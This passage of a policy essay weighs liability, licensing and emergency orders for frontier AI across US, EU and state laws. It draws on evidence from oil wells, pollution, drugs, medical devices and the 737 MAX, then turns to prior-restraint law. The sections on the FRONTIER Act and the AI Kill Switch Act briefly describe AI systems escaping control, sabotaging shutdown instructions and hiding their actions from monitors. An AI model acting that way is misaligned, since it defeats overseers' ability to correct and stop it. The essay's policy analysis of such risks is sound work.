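### Earlier bans on unsafe release

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could help cause "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

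This was a prior control but not a licence. The developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was reasonable, knowing that California's attorney general might disagree and sue.

In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed what the attorney general could do before harm occurred. Under the amended bill, the state could collect a civil penalty for an unsafe release only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction to stop a dangerous release before it harmed anyone.

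The amendment weakened the minimum standard. A developer that skipped its tests would have owed no penalty if no harm resulted. An injunction would have helped only if the attorney general discovered the omission in time. The penalty for a first violation was also modest for a large company, at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, although the developer would have owed victims damages as well.

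Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. For example, the bill would not have covered a cheap virus-prediction program.

New York's legislators passed a similar prohibition in June 2025 in the first version of the RAISE Act, which barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which followed in early 2026, removed the prohibition and replaced most of the text with requirements modelled on California's SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

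### Laws that mainly require disclosure

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its plan, but cannot stop a release merely because the model is dangerous.

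SB 53 therefore holds companies to their promises without deciding what they must promise, so a developer whose plan requires little can comply easily. Publishing the plan still lets journalists, customers and rival companies see that it is weak, and a victim's lawyers could use a broken promise as evidence of carelessness. In this way the law resembles Mill's register of poison sales.

Anthropic supported the state disclosure laws, but its June 2026 policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that AI is advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough. The company's position had changed somewhat since 2024, when it asked California to rely on deterrence rather than enforcement before harm occurs.

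Incident reports are useful only if companies file them. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents that show this duty is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. LawAI thinks unclear wording in the act may partly explain this.

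### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. The developer does not need approval before release, but has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft.

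Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

The EU is also strengthening liability, although the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, and the maker owes them no less if a third party also contributed to the harm. Victims still have to show that the product was defective and caused their injury, which may be difficult if a criminal misused a model that worked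 as designed.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give someone help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. This threshold is far below a global catastrophe, so the secretary could act against lesser dangers too.

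The word "imminent" may restrict the secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the requirement applies to the risk rather than the harm. A material chance of an attack five years from now is arguably a present risk, though a court might read the phrase more narrowly.

An emergency order could go through several stages:

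1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the order can come first.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order based on written findings.
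4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only after making new findings.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A company losing $50 million a day to the delay could therefore lose $2.25 billion before a judge considered whether the danger was real. Even then, the judge would decide only whether the final order was arbitrary or unlawful, not whether they would have made the same decision. This leaves officials with much of the bargaining power that Loesel fears.

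The bill would also limit that power. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order without materially different facts, and would have to tell Congress about each order within three days and lift it once the danger had passed. These orders would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if officials used export controls for that purpose instead. But officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

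An order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly helped the developer evade it, but it could not retrieve copies that strangers had already downloaded.

### Auditors and state laws under the FRONTIER Act

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent, government-licensed auditor. The auditor would report at least every six months on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. The developer would not need the auditor's approval to release a model.

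Auditors would have almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This removes one reason for an auditor to be careful, though perhaps a weak one, since a firm with $50 million could pay for very little of the damage from a catastrophe. Perhaps few firms would take the work without immunity. The government could revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to be unsafe, and that threat may deter carelessness more than the threat of a lawsuit would.

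The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the targets included SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws survive. She had not published the new version's full text by the end of the month.

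Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a House vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that the shape of their AI legislation is still unclear.

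### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require companies, before anything goes wrong, to build a way to shut down their AI systems. The government could order them to use it only after the homeland security secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred.

Under the bill, an incident can be a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no one is harmed. The bill therefore suits a system that shows signs of escaping control, since officials could intervene before it hurt anyone. Behaviour that is merely unintended counts as an incident only if it causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

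It suits deliberate misuse less well. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen may be following its user's instructions, with no sabotage or concealment for officials to detect. Officials might be unable to act until people had died, although the company would have to be able to cut off a suspicious user sooner.

The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to train and that are offered, through an online service or something similar, by companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, without waiting for a final order. Ignoring an order could cost it $20 million a day. The House received the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

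### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill, under which a judge would make the first decision on whether to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal court in Washington, and that other federal agencies could not suspend one. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model.

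Compared with the FRONTIER Act, this would make it harder for an official to use an order as a threat, because the company would lose nothing until a judge agreed. The disadvantage is delay. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but they would have to decide a technical question quickly, perhaps from secret evidence.

Amodei went further on 30 November, when he outlined five kinds of regulation, as Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. He proposed letting the government block risky training and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a pause would give outsiders time to find a danger while the company could still withhold the model. It would do little good unless someone tested the model during that time and could act on the result.

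### Whether obeying the rules excuses a company

Under Amodei's principles, a company that complied with the regulations could still be held liable. The advantage of using both regulation and liability depends on this rule. In the example of the two AI companies, the second takes extra care because it would have to pay for an attack even if it had met the minimum standard. If compliance were a complete defence, the second company would take only basic care. The regulator would then have to require extra care of both companies, and the total cost would rise from $270 million to $330 million.

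American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, not as a complete defence, but there are exceptions. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's lawsuit over its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue over a drug's FDA-approved warning label. The rulings differed because of the wording and history of the two sets of federal rules, so Congress can choose either result for AI if it writes the law clearly.

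A serious argument for the compliance defence is that full liability can keep beneficial products off the market. Suppose the virus program would bring the public $10 billion in benefits, of which its maker would earn $1 billion, and would cause $2 billion in expected harm. Society would gain from its release, but a maker liable for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion and might not release it. If an expert agency has weighed the program's benefits and risks, the defence lets the public have it.

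That argument is strongest when the agency has examined the particular product and knows about as much as its maker, and much weaker when a company has only published a plan or met a general minimum standard.

SB 1047 took a middle course. A court deciding whether a developer had been careful would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan and how closely the developer had followed it, but neither factor would have been conclusive.

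The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives developers no immunity, and it preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers. This appears to include ordinary negligence law. It would not include a state law that imposed strict liability only on AI developers, but such a law might remain in force anyway, because the bill overrides state law only on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

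Other members of Congress want to strengthen liability directly. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, released in March 2026, would let people sue AI developers for negligence or under strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a draft from a House Democrat would also make it easier for victims to sue developers. Either draft could supply the liability that a minimum standard needs alongside it.

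## What the evidence shows about deterrence and about official approval

Combining a minimum standard with liability works only if companies respond to the threat of damages and officials set the standard sensibly. Economists have tested both assumptions for oil wells, factories, medicines and medical devices, but nobody has tested them for globally catastrophic misuse, because none has happened.

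### Texas oil companies that had to post bonds

An oil well can pollute groundwater, and a *blowout*, an uncontrolled release of oil or gas, can kill workers. A small driller that causes such damage may go bankrupt and leave others to pay. In 2001 Texas legislators decided that every driller must have a bond, a promise by an insurer or bank to pay if the driller does not.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the rule's staggered introduction to study its effect on output. Texas drillers renew their licences every year in a month that the state assigns, and each needed a bond at its first renewal after February 2002. Some therefore needed one in March 2002, while otherwise similar companies had until the following February. Boomhower could compare the two groups' output in the same month, when both faced the same oil price. For accidents and pollution, he mainly compared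 Texas before and after the rule, using Louisiana to check for industry-wide changes.

The rule mostly affected small companies. In the year from March 2002, 28.3% of the smallest fifth of drillers left the industry, up from 16.5% the year before, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Among the largest fifth, the share rose from 7.0% to 7.1%. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 3 unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. Water-protection violations fell by about 25%. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69% in Texas, or by 51% when Boomhower allowed for changes in Louisiana.

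The difference between small and large drillers is good evidence that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the damage, since a new technology or a change in the oil price would probably have affected both groups. The evidence on blowouts is weaker because Boomhower had only statewide totals and could not tell whether small companies caused the fall.

Some of the improvement came from replacing careless companies rather than reforming them. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the drillers with the worst records left the market and production moved to larger companies. This would not work for a global catastrophe, because no company is large enough to pay for the damage.

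The bond was a prior control because a driller needed it before the state would renew its licence. The Texas results therefore support compulsory insurance of the kind Weil and Trout want for AI, but only for harms small enough to insure. Even for oil wells, states often set the bond too low. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho found that bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small to cover the cost of plugging the average abandoned well.

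Companies can also transfer a liability to someone who will never pay it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) followed hundreds of thousands of well sales and other transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-earning wells tend to go to companies with little value, and the new owners are less likely to plug them. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* that the bill for abandoned wells in Texas had reached a record $202 million by May 2026.

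### Parent companies after the Bestfoods ruling

The US Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, sometimes decades after a factory has closed. The average cleanup of a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million, which a small subsidiary may not have. Some federal appeals courts used to make the parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility directly.

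Suppose a subsidiary with $20 million has a 10% chance of causing a $43 million cleanup, and $3 million of new equipment would remove the risk. If the parent has to cover any shortfall, the equipment saves the two companies an expected $4.3 million, so it is worth buying. If the parent doesn't have to cover the shortfall, the companies can lose only the subsidiary's $20 million. The equipment then saves them an expected $2 million, which is less than it costs, so they don't buy it.

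Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested whether companies behave this way. They compared factories in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with those in regions where the courts had already protected them. Their sample covered 6,953 parents, and they adjusted for differences between parents and between chemicals so that a slump in one industry would not distort the result.

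Over the next five years, the factories whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so increased production doesn't explain the extra pollution. The effect was concentrated among subsidiaries in poor financial health, which are the most likely to leave a parent with a bill.

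This gives advocates of liability some encouragement, because companies had evidently been spending money to avoid cleanup costs that might arise many years later. But they spent less as soon as a court put the parent company's money out of reach, as the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts.

The change of 5% to 9% may seem small because the ruling removed only part of the threat of liability. Subsidiaries still had their own assets to lose, and other pollution laws still applied. Akey and Appel therefore did not measure how companies would behave without any liability, or with a possible loss thousands of times larger than their assets. They also measured pollution in pounds, which is a poor guide to the harm it did.

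An AI company could put its most dangerous product in a subsidiary with little money. Punitive damages would then reach only the subsidiary, unless the law also held the parent company responsible.

Both studies examine harm that companies cause directly, whereas in deliberate misuse a criminal uses a company's product to cause harm. Fear of having to pay damages might lead the maker of the virus-prediction program to screen its customers more carefully, but neither study can show how many attackers the screening would stop. The studies also don't test whether the threat of prison deters attackers.

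### Drug approval that is too strict and too lax

Critics of licensing say officials are too cautious, and they usually cite the FDA. Whether the FDA is too cautious about a drug depends on the disease it treats.

A trial can mislead officials by making a useless drug look effective by chance, or by failing to show that a useful one works. The conventional standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. A stricter standard would let fewer useless drugs through, but with trials of the same size it would also reject more useful ones.

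Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the approval standard that would do the least expected harm for each disease. They used American data on death and disability from each disease to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. The conventional threshold allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective treatment, the paper's 2015 draft put the best threshold at 27.9%, about eleven times as lenient. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was stricter than 2.5%.

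The pancreatic figure looks reckless until one counts the drugs that a strict standard rejects. Suppose a trial is large enough to detect 80% of useful drugs at the conventional threshold, and researchers test 100 useful drugs and 100 useless ones:

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Useful drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2 or 3 | 20 |
| 27.9% | 28 | 1 |

The lenient threshold lets through about 25 more useless drugs and about 19 more useful ones. It is better if rejecting a useful drug does at least 1.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one. Rejecting a useful drug probably does that much more harm when the patient will otherwise die within months.

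The calculation evaluates a statistical rule, but FDA officials sometimes accept weaker evidence for drugs that treat deadly diseases, so their decisions may be closer to the ideal than the rule is. The result also depends on how one values a year of illness against a death, and on how many of the drugs that reach a trial work.

The method can still help with dangerous technology, because officials must compare the harm from each kind of mistake. In the earlier example, the virus-prediction program would save 10,000 lives but might cause an epidemic that killed 500 million people. Release is the better choice only if the chance of that epidemic is below 1 in 50,000.

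No trial could establish such a low figure. Even if testers could safely repeat the release under realistic conditions, they would need about 150,000 releases without an epidemic to be 95% confident that the chance of one was below 1 in 50,000. Drug regulators can learn how often they err from what happens to patients, but an official who approves the virus program would rely on expert judgment about how attackers behave and on tests of what the program can do.

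### Deaths from expensive electricity in Japan

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that the higher prices led people to use less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather, when heating protects health.

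*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, an earlier version of the paper, compared these deaths with the toll of the accident. In a summary of that version, the economists gave an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projection of 130 from radiation. They calculated that higher electricity prices had probably killed more people than that within four years, if the effect they measured held across the whole country. The later version has a milder title, and its abstract omits the comparison.

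The comparison is striking but incomplete. Most of the deaths on the accident's side came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. More importantly, the reactors were closed to prevent another accident, and we can't count the deaths this may have prevented. If higher electricity prices killed about 1,400 people, the shutdown would have saved lives overall only if it removed, for example, a 10% chance of an accident that killed more than 14,000. That seems unlikely given how few people radiation killed at Fukushima, but it depends on the risk of future reactor accidents, which the mortality figures don't measure.

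Burning fossil fuels also pollutes the air, and any deaths from that pollution would add to the shutdown's death toll. But the government could have prevented some of the deaths from cold by helping poor households pay for heating, without restarting any reactors.

The study supports Wildavsky's claim that precautions can cause deaths that nobody notices. Economists detected these deaths because Japan keeps good records of prices, temperatures and mortality. If officials delay an AI model that would have helped to develop a vaccine, no such records will exist, so nobody will know whether the delay caused many deaths or none.

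### Medical devices that moved to lighter regulation

Studies so far have examined liability and official caution separately. Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied medical devices for which lawsuits partly replaced official review.

The FDA puts each type of medical device in one of three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need approval based on clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs about $24 million. Makers of Class I devices generally need only register. The agency sometimes moves a type of device down a class.

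Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared devices that moved with three other groups: devices with a similar history of patents or injuries, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA moved only years later. The results for the two kinds of move were different:

| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
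| Official review | Became lighter | Mostly ended |
| Makers' exposure to lawsuits | Little change | Increased |
| New patents | More than doubled | Up 62%, but not clearly in the preferred comparison |
| Serious injuries | No clear change, but possibly more hospitalizations | Hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% |

Surprisingly, injuries fell when review ended. Rogers attributes this to liability. In the 1990s, makers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had met federal requirements. They lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I, and larger companies, which had more to lose, worked harder on safety. Small companies, which could escape large damages through bankruptcy, improved less.

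In 2015 the FDA ended review for another group of devices. Their makers had already lost the defence and could be sued, so only the review changed. Rogers found no detectable change in safety. This suggests that lawsuits, not the end of review, made the earlier devices safer. It is also evidence against excusing AI companies from liability because they comply with regulations. For these low-risk devices, review seems to have added little to the threat of lawsuits.

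Rogers relies on injury reports, many of which come from the manufacturers. A company that fears lawsuits may have a reason to report fewer injuries. Rogers answers that the law on reporting is strict and that reports did not fall after 2015. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the manufacturers' exposure to lawsuits did not change in 2015. Patents after the earlier moves were about twice as likely to mention safety, which is better evidence.

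The FDA also chose to move devices with good safety records, so the fall in injuries cannot show what would happen if the agency stopped reviewing pacemakers. The move from Class III to Class II is the closer comparison for a dangerous technology, and there lighter review brought no gain in safety. Rogers had only 12 cases of this kind, and Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* described the injury results in an earlier version of Rogers's paper as mixed and somewhat noisy.

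Lighter review had better results for older types of device. Rogers estimates that it stops making injuries more serious, on average, once a type of device has existed for about 30 years if it moved from Class III, or about 63 years if it moved from Class II. By then, engineers know how the device tends to fail. Both estimates are rough because they come from fitting a straight line to scattered results. Even so, they give little support for lighter review of frontier AI, since GPT-2 appeared only in 2019 and each new model may fail in ways its predecessors did not.

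Rogers suggests making small companies carry liability insurance, so that they too have something to lose, but insurers could not cover a global catastrophe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Prior approval failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe before it carried passengers. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a new flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a faulty sensor.

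Fortune (2025) reports that prosecutors accused Boeing of deceiving regulators about this system. The FAA had also left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Even a diligent and honest agency can approve a dangerous product if it depends on the applicant for information, and the same could easily happen with AI.

Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. Officials who can still withdraw a product may not do so until there has been more than one disaster, and after an engineered epidemic they might not get another chance.

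Boeing's punishment came slowly. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed to put off the prosecution if it paid and reformed. Hoodline's *Boeing Crash Families Shot Down as Appeals Court Slams Door on Case* (2026) reports that the department later concluded Boeing had broken that agreement. Boeing then offered to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the terms.

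In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute Boeing if the company paid or invested another $1.1 billion, including about $444.5 million for the victims' families. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he thought he had no authority to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

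The families lost their appeal in March 2026. Their lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case, more than seven years after the first crash.

Boeing lost billions of dollars while the aircraft could not fly, on top of what the criminal case cost it. Those losses came from regulators' power to ground the aircraft, so a prior control had much of the effect of a penalty. But even the prospect of losses on this scale had not made Boeing careful enough.

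One case cannot show whether certification is worth having. The FAA approved a dangerous design, but the case doesn't show how many others engineers corrected because they knew the agency would check. It does suggest that a licensing agency needs its own tests and a way to punish companies that mislead it. Lying to a regulator is a crime even if nobody dies, so prosecutors could act before a disaster if someone discovered the lie in time.

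### Events with no accident record

Boomhower could study blowouts because Texas had ten years of monthly figures. Nobody will have comparable data on global catastrophes. Suppose the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a licensing law would cut it in half. The chance of getting through a century with no catastrophe would be about 90% without the law and 95% with it. A country with the law and one without it would most likely have identical records after 100 years, even though the law would have been extremely valuable.

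Researchers therefore have to study smaller events and assume that the larger risk changes in a similar way. The Texas figures show how uncertain that assumption is. The same rule was followed by a 25% fall in violations and a fall of at least 51% in blowouts, so someone who had only the figures on violations would have underestimated the effect on the more serious accidents. With another technology, researchers could overestimate the effect on the larger risk, for instance if a company blocked clumsy criminals but not skilled ones.

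Attackers also differ from accidents because they can choose where to strike. Suppose ten companies sell similar virus-prediction programs, and the threat of damages leads nine of them to adopt safeguards that halve the risk. If an accident had been equally likely at each company, the total risk of one would fall by 45%. The risk of an attack might hardly fall, because an attacker who could buy from any of the ten would buy from the company without the safeguards.

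In both Texas and Rogers's study, liability on its own was least effective against small companies with little to lose. An attacker would have good reason to look for such a supplier. A licensing rule could require safeguards from all ten companies, but only if officials knew which safeguards worked and the attacker could not buy the program abroad.

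## Whether free-speech law allows prior control

Even if officials knew which safeguards the virus-prediction program needed, an American court might stop them from requiring a licence for it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". A scientific paper is speech, but a machine that makes DNA is not, so the amendment hardly affects a licence to sell such a machine. A computer program is harder to classify, because people can read some programs as well as run them.

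The First Amendment also limits punishment after publication, but American judges are most hostile to prior restraint, which in its narrow legal sense applies only to speech.

### The wartime exceptions in *Near v. Minnesota*

After the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper, attacked the city's police chief in 1927, the county attorney went to court to shut it down, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Near v. Minnesota*. A Minnesota law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4 in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931).

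In Near v. Minnesota, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes agreed with Blackstone that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication. Anyone a newspaper had wronged could sue it afterwards. Minnesota argued that closing scandalous newspapers would keep the peace and prevent assaults and other crimes, but the Court rejected that justification. A government that wants to restrain publication therefore needs a stronger reason than ordinary crime prevention.

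Hughes did allow exceptions. A government could block the publication of obscenity, incitement to violence and, in wartime, the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops. He did not need these exceptions to decide the case, but later judges have built on them. The troopship example is the closest to catastrophic misuse, because prosecuting an editor afterward cannot reverse the soldiers' deaths.

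### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Four days after hearing arguments in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), six Supreme Court justices sided with the newspapers. Their joint opinion, only a few sentences long, held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint, but it set no detailed test.

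The test lawyers usually quote comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that publishing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

Justice William Brennan was stricter about proof. He would not allow even a temporary order based on "surmise or conjecture", and he wanted evidence that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a ship at sea. But he left open whether the government could suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, even in peacetime. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no restraint on the press at all.

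White added two points that matter for dangerous technology. Congress had passed no law authorizing such an order, and he might have seen the case differently if it had. He also warned that the newspapers could be prosecuted after publishing, because the government may be entitled to a conviction even when it fails to justify a prior restraint.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later, the government brought a case that involved both a statute and a weapon. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. One of the editors asked the Department of Energy to check the manuscript's technical details. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret parts, and when the magazine refused, the government sued.

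They relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information *born secret* because it is classified from the moment it exists. The rule can apply to a private citizen who works out such information without seeing a government document. The act forbids anyone to disclose the data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

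In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal district judge Robert Warren granted a prior restraint that barred a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, but he found that the article contained key ideas missing from public sources and could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs, about 26 years after the United States first exploded one. He saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

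Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, the government had given no convincing security reason for suppressing them, and no statute had applied. He relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

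### Certain damage or a small chance of catastrophe

Warren's argument resembles Sunstein's case for guarding against the worst outcome, but it is hard to reconcile with Stewart's test, which requires near-certainty of harm. Suppose that publishing a paper on viruses carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 500 million people. A judge applying Stewart's test would allow publication, but a judge who compared the harm from wrongly allowing it with the harm from wrongly forbidding it might forbid it.

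Warren said that the government had also passed Stewart's test, since he counted the faster spread of hydrogen bombs as the damage. Publication was unlikely to cause a nuclear war, but he thought it would definitely help other countries build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Officials could similarly argue that the virus paper would definitely make a weapon easier to build, even if nobody ever built one.

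This way of describing the damage makes the test much easier to pass. A great deal of useful biology makes some weapon slightly easier to build, just as Mill pointed out that almost any freedom makes some crime easier. A judge would need to ask how much easier the weapon becomes to build and how bad it would be. Warren asked both questions, but Stewart's wording gives no guidance on how to weigh the answers.

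### How the case collapsed

The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the injunction because the government had mistakenly declassified two reports and left them for several years on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Government lawyers admitted that one report revealed all three ideas they were calling the essential secret. Warren refused in a second ruling in June 1979. Officials had removed the reports as soon as they noticed the error, and he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. He also thought that speculation in newspapers and magazines was much less useful to a bomb designer than Morland's accurate and complete account.

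Meanwhile, other people were working out the secret for themselves. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing the published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the secret in a letter to another senator. After one newspaper published his letter and others threatened to, the government dropped its case and the appeals court vacated the injunction, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. *The Progressive* printed the article in November.

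According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the restraint lasted six months and nineteen days. That is a short time to keep a secret that other countries might use decades later. But a delay of that length could be valuable if officials used it to prepare, for example by stockpiling a treatment before anyone published a method for making a virus. However, the lawsuit drew attention to the secret and gave people a reason to look for it.

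The Federation of American Scientists warned Warren that the same conflict could arise over recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources. Scientists later disagreed over whether to publish research on bird flu, but no American court had to decide that dispute.

### Licensing speech after *Freedman v. Maryland*

Unlike an injunction against one publisher, a licensing law also burdens people whose work is harmless. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway.

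In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Under Maryland's law, an exhibitor who disagreed with the censors had to start the court case himself, and nothing guaranteed him a quick decision. The Court set three conditions for a system of this kind:

1. The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
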